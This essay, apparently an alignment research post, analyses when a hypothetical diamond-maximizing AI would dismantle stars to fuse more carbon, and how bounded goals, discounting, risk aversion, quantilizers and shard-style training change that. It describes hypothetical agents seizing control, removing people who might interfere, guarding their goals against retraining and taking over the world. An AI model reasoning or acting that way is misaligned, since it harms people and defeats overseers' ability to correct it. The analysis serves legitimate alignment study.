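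A diamond maximizer would have a reason to go beyond chemistry, because only nuclear reactions can make more carbon. An observer who studied only the goal's definition of diamond and the finished crystals would find no reference to fusion in either. To foresee that the agent would dismantle a star, the observer would also have to ask which physical processes could produce more diamond.

Laboratory tests might also fail to show whether an agent has an atomic model or a nuclear one. In a laboratory that never got hotter than a furnace, agents with either model could make the same diamonds from the same graphite, and their plans would differ only once they had access to something like a star.

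### Is the difficulty an artifact of the example?

The archived Arbital thread does not name the commenter who called the ontology problem an artifact of the toy goal. The commenter may well have been Paul Christiano, who had similar doubts about the article on diamond maximizers.

According to the commenter, pointing to the valuable things in a hand-written model of the world is an obvious dead end for human values and almost as obvious a dead end for diamond. The commenter argued that a better agent would learn what a word refers to from its perceptions. If its model of physics changed, it could repeat the learning process, or its beliefs about the word's meaning would adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection, and that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gave a subtler justification when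 pressed, which nobody seemed to have published.

Nobody replied in the thread, but the article contains part of an answer. Yudkowsky repeatedly calls the hand-built model unrealistic and uses it to show how a fixed ontology fails. He also suggests ways to avoid fixing the ontology, such as identifying diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures, or having the agent ask its programmers about ambiguous cases. He warns that what counts as a programmer can also become ambiguous if the agent's definition depends on outdated physics.

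De Blanc argues against defining the goal itself in terms of perceptions, because a reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes that designers want in the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal. The objection still stands, because an agent could learn what "diamond" means from its perceptions and still aim at diamonds in the world. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and disputed only whether this was a sensible way to describe or attack it.

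For carbon, the objection seems mostly right. An agent that had learned chemistry from observation would have strong reasons to identify carbon with nuclei of six protons, and it would avoid all the failures of AIXI-atomic. But a better way of learning the concept would not change how much carbon the agent could make. If it still wanted as much diamond as possible, it would plan to dismantle the Sun whether its designer had taught it the concept with photographs of gemstones or written out the predicate by hand.

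## When a diamond maximizer would not take this route

The case for fusion assumes that every additional atom of diamond counts toward the agent's goal, that carbon is scarce, that a reaction can make more of it, and that the agent can spare the resources to run that reaction. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may have no reason to fuse a star's matter into carbon. However, some changes that seem to remove the reason only delay the fusion or reduce the amount of it.

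### A goal with an upper limit

Suppose an agent wants a billion tonnes of diamond and no more. If the Earth is 0.1 percent carbon, it holds about six billion times that much, so the agent could meet its target by pressing graphite. It would need fusion only if its target exceeded the carbon within reach, and then only to make up the shortfall. Even doubling the carbon in a solar mass of gas would use only about one part in 385 of the gas.

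Limiting the agent's utility is not the same as limiting the amount of diamond it wants. The function

U = 1 − exp(−N/N₀)

never exceeds 1, but it rises with every added atom N, whatever the constant N₀. If fusion cost nothing, an agent with this goal would fuse everything it could. The limit removes the incentive only if utility stops rising at an amount that existing carbon can supply.

A fixed target also leaves some reason to seek control. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI that builds widgets and loses utility according to the squared distance between its output v and a target of 15. Its expected utility is

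E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary, efficient production can bring the average to 15 and the last term to zero. But the AI can still gain by making its output more predictable, for example by building spare capacity, taking over its supply chains or removing people who might interfere.

A diamond agent with a target of this kind would guard its billion tonnes and keep unused graphite as a reserve, so it would not need new carbon. It might fuse hydrogen into helium for power, but it would not have to fuse the helium into carbon.

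### Discounting the future

In Yudkowsky's utility function, a year of diamond in the distant future counts as much as a year of diamond now. An agent that discounted the future at a rate r would multiply the value of diamond at time t by e^(−rt). Suppose that it had to give up all the diamond it could make from existing carbon in exchange for g times as much after a delay t, where g is the gain factor. The exchange would pay only if g × e^(−rt) is greater than 1, which means

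t < ln(g) / r

| Discount rate per year | Longest worthwhile delay for solar gas (g = 385) | For thin early gas (g = 200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 86 years | 180 years |
| 1 percent | 600 years | 1,200 years |
| 0.1 percent | 6,000 years | 12,000 years |
| 0.001 percent | 600,000 years | 1.2 million years |

The 7 percent rate comes from *Rationalists don't care about the future*, which bases its discounting on investments that double in value about every ten years. A much larger gain factor lengthens the acceptable delay only slightly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of that factor.

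Converting a star takes far longer than most of these delays, about 2.3 million years if the heat has to escape through the star's own gas. An agent would accept that wait only if its discount rate were below about 0.00026 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, all the carbon that a solar mass could yield, if delivered 12,900 years from now, would be worth less than a single atom of diamond today.

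But fusion does not require the agent to give up any diamond, because the fuel is hydrogen and helium, which cannot form diamond. The agent could crystallize the existing carbon first and then fuse the remaining gas, and each new carbon atom would still add a little to its utility.

The new carbon would also not have to arrive all at once. If the agent produced it at a steady rate over a conversion time T, its discounted value relative to that of the existing diamond would be about

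(g − 1) / (rT)

For a gain factor of 385, a discount rate of 1 percent and a period of 2.3 million years, this is 1.7 percent. Discounting leaves a very small but still positive gain.

If the same machines could either mine carbon or prepare for fusion, a discounting agent would mine first. Once the accessible carbon ran out, the machines would have no better use than preparing for fusion. Exponential discounting shrinks the value of all later options by the same factor, so the agent would then compare its remaining options as if it were starting afresh. It might burn the helium before the hydrogen, since pure helium could finish burning in about 150,000 years.

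A short horizon would be more effective than a discount rate at keeping the agent from making carbon by fusion. Arbital's AIXI-atomic, for example, adds up expected diamond only over a finite period. If that period were a century and never moved forward, diamond made later would have no value, and the agent would have no reason to begin a conversion that could not produce diamond before the century ended.

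An agent without a discount rate has the opposite problem, because it may always gain by building more capacity before it makes any diamond. The finite supply of matter limits this delay, since once the agent has collected all the gas it can reach, further expansion cannot increase the total amount of carbon it could make.

### Risk and rivals

Suppose an attempt at fusion has probability p of multiplying the amount of diamond by 385, and that failure destroys everything. An agent whose utility is proportional to the amount of diamond would make the attempt if p were above 0.26 percent. If its utility were the square root of the amount, p would have to exceed 5.1 percent. With the bounded function above and N₀ equal to the existing amount of carbon, p would have to exceed 63 percent.

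Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The hope is that even a misaligned AI of this kind would often prefer a likely, modest payment to a rebellion that is unlikely to succeed. A risk-averse diamond agent might likewise accept a guaranteed supply of graphite instead of trying to seize the Sun.

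The all-or-nothing gamble is as artificial as giving up all existing diamond. An agent could move its finished diamond to a safe distance and test the process on a small batch of gas. If failure would use up only fuel it could not otherwise use, any chance of success would justify the attempt, even for a risk-averse agent.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* gives other reasons for delay. A very capable agent might still avoid large, irreversible steps while it had much to learn. It might discover physics that allows a better plan, or an intelligent rival might notice the power output and attack. The fusion would be hard to hide, because a solar mass of gas giving off heat as fast as it safely could would shine about 38,000 times as brightly as the Sun.

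The agent would lose little by waiting at first, because the Sun's slow fusion of hydrogen into helium does not reduce the maximum amount of carbon it could make. According to the post, its cautious agent would still eventually convert everything into paperclips. Some commenters add that the agent would want control of the Earth even while gathering knowledge, and that reckless agents might defeat cautious ones.

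Rivals could take some of the gas, but the gain factor would be the same for the rest. An agent that expected competition for the gas would have reason to claim it early, even if it waited much longer before fusing it.

The goal might also change over a project that lasts millions of years. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun considers a population of paperclip-making machines without a central authority. Machines that put slightly more effort into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips would eventually dominate, and paperclip production might die out. A diamond maximizer that delegated its work to copies would have to prevent the same thing.

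### Too little fuel

A large gain factor doesn't help an agent that lacks the energy for the conversion. If the Earth is 0.1 percent carbon, its gain factor is about 1,000, higher than the Sun's. But most of the planet is oxygen, iron, silicon and magnesium, and turning these into carbon takes energy.

Oxygen takes the least energy to convert, at least 3.6 MeV for each carbon atom. With no waste, an agent confined to the Earth could use all the sunlight that reaches the planet for five billion years to increase its carbon by about 16 percent. Fusing all the hydrogen in the oceans would release about four times as much energy, enough to add about another 65 percent. The two sources together would not double the agent's carbon, and real machines would achieve much less.

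If an agent started with a white dwarf that was two-fifths carbon and the rest oxygen, the gain factor would be only 2.5. With no hydrogen left, the agent would have to burn some of the oxygen to iron to power converting the rest to carbon. At perfect efficiency, this would use up 27 percent of the oxygen, so the agent could slightly more than double its carbon. If most of the energy were wasted, the conversion might not be worth attempting.

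### Iron instead of diamond

Agents with other goals would also have reasons to transmute matter. Doug Clow argued that any civilization spreading among the stars would need vast amounts of energy, and that nuclear reactions are the obvious source. Fusing light nuclei and splitting heavy ones both release energy, and both yield products closer to iron, so the civilization would leave a trail of iron. If it also bent the iron into attractive curves, which would take little extra effort, an observer might conclude that it wanted paperclips.

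One reply was that black holes can supply far more energy. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases about 0.9 percent of the energy in the hydrogen's mass. Matter spiralling into a black hole can release about 6 percent if the hole is not rotating, and up to 42 percent if it rotates as fast as possible. A civilization that wanted more energy might therefore fuse its fuel to iron and then drop the iron into a black hole. Clow accepted the point but noted that moving iron also takes energy, so the iron might stay where it was for a long time.

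Another critic objected to the word "maximizer" because a civilization that produces iron as waste would use as little matter as its real purposes allowed, while a paperclip maximizer would use as much as possible. The objection seems right, so an observer could tell from the trail of iron alone that someone had extracted nuclear energy, but not what the energy was for.

Actual paperclip makers would have a direct reason to fuse lighter elements into iron, and Arun imagines them asking whether they could do so economically. The table compares several open-ended goals for one solar mass of gas, using the 2026 surface abundances.

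| Goal | Where nuclear burning should stop | Largest gain over the supply without transmutation |
|---|---|---|
| Solid hydrogen | before it starts | 1.4 times |
| Water ice | at oxygen, with some hydrogen kept back | about 150 times |
| Diamond | at carbon | about 385 times |
| Iron paperclips | at iron | about 800 times |

The hydrogen figure assumes that the agent also breaks every heavier nucleus into protons, which would take a lot of energy. It would be easier to stop the Sun from burning its hydrogen.

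An agent with any open-ended goal that needs a rare element would therefore probably use nuclear processing. Stopping at carbon is specific to making diamond, because an agent that wanted energy would continue fusion up to iron. A diamond maximizer would also avoid letting matter fall into black holes, since every twelve nucleons lost could have become a carbon atom.

### Variables the goal leaves out

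Russell (2014), a computer scientist, warns in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The diamond predicate does not include temperature or density, and the plan raises both far above everyday values. But the agent would keep the temperature around 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, although it could go higher, because fusion at much lower or much higher temperatures would leave less carbon.

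Density fits Russell's description better. Denser helium leaves more carbon when it fuses, so the agent would compress it until further compression no longer increased the total amount of diamond it could make.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains the difference with a formal model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and gain more of something in its objective.

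The model fits hydrogen but not temperature, because a hotter gas does not simply leave less matter for diamond. Every twelve nucleons left in a star, an ocean or a living thing mean one fewer carbon atom, so a diamond maximizer has a reason to reduce all of these as far as possible. The extreme values that would matter most to people are therefore the amounts of sunlight, water and life that remain.

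Adding these things to the objective might not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) discuss the criticism that objectives can also fail by simplifying what people value instead of leaving it out. One of their examples is a railway junction with four switch settings. An agent could agree with people about three of them but rate the fourth highest, even though it makes two trains crash. If the agent were a powerful optimizer, it would choose that setting.

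### Agents that only want a lot of diamond

An agent can make diamond without being a maximizer. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how ordinary training methods might produce such an agent. It would first learn about the world from large amounts of data, including examples of people seeking diamonds. The trainers would then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects, such as sapphires and chairs. Later they would give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each.

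Turner expects the training to produce many "shards", or influences on the agent's decisions that are triggered by particular situations. The strongest would favour diamonds, and others would favour power, games or human approval. As the agent came to understand its training, it would protect its interest in diamonds from further change, because losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds. In the story, it eventually takes over the world and makes a great many diamonds.

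In a note added in December 2022, Turner stresses that the goal in the story is not a diamond maximizer. Turner writes that getting an agent to settle on optimizing a single quantity such as diamonds "seems extremely hard and anti-natural", and prefers the comparison to an AI that really helps people but also has other goals.

Critics replied that this changes the problem, because the diamond maximizer was meant to help people learn how to reliably give a mind any chosen goal. They thought people would learn little about this from building an agent that happens to make a lot of diamond. They also doubted that the training would work. The agent might become interested in glitter, cut stones or being near diamonds instead, and training on tasks that required real thinking would reinforce goals unrelated to diamond. When the agent later resolved the conflicts among its values, it might not favour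 diamond at all.

Turner agreed that the wrong interests might form but thought fairly simple changes to training could prevent this. He also argued that an agent with a strong interest in diamonds would reject any new values that it expected to produce fewer diamonds. That answer is convincing if the interest already concerns diamonds themselves and dominates the agent's decisions, but the critics dispute both points.

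Whether the agent would turn to fusion depends less on whether it is a pure maximizer than on whether it still wants more diamond after using the accessible carbon. Even if it compromised among its goals and devoted only 1 percent of a star to diamond, fusing that 1 percent would yield almost four times as much carbon as the whole star contained at the start. But an agent that mainly wanted to see diamonds or be near them could be satisfied with what it already had.

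The training would also affect the agent's attitude to risk. In Turner's story, the trainers reward the agent for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over a guaranteed two, which is the opposite of what Forethought recommends. An agent trained in Turner's way would be more willing to gamble on fusion.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an agent optimizes, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. It might, for example, pick from the best 1 percent of plans that ordinary diamond manufacturers might propose. If one in a billion of all their plans involved dismantling a star, the quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in ten million times. This protection would disappear if the plans came from an agent that already wanted to maximize diamond.

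Comments on *AGI is likely to be cautious* discuss another design, in which agents handle small tasks in short sessions and then forget them. One agent might arrange the machines in a diamond factory and another might operate a press, but neither would have a goal that extended to the stars. One commenter doubted that developers would keep agents so short-sighted if this made them less capable.

### Keeping the agent to chemistry

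Designers could also try to limit a diamond maximizer to chemistry. Under that limit, the agent would make 99.7 percent less diamond from a solar mass of gas than it could with fusion.

A rule against operating nuclear reactors would not be enough to enforce the limit. The agent could wait for the Sun to become a white dwarf and then take it apart. If the remnant had half the Sun's present mass and was two-fifths carbon, the agent would collect nearly 80 times as much carbon as the Sun contains now. It could also separate about 0.3 solar masses of helium from other gases and pile it together, and the helium would ignite under its own weight. An effective rule would have to cover the results the agent foresees as well as the actions it takes.

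Limiting the agent's knowledge would be less reliable. An agent that believed in permanent atoms might discover nuclear physics or, like AIXI-atomic, act on a bizarre explanation of what it saw. Arbital advises designers to clearly mark any assumption about physics that would make an AI fail catastrophically if it were wrong. The assumption that an agent will never learn about nuclei would be one of these.

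A more direct method is to count only atoms that were already carbon when the agent started. This works even if the agent understands nuclear physics. But the agent might still use fusion to power its equipment for collecting the Sun's existing carbon, since a reactor burning a small part of the Sun's hydrogen could supply the energy much sooner than sunlight could.
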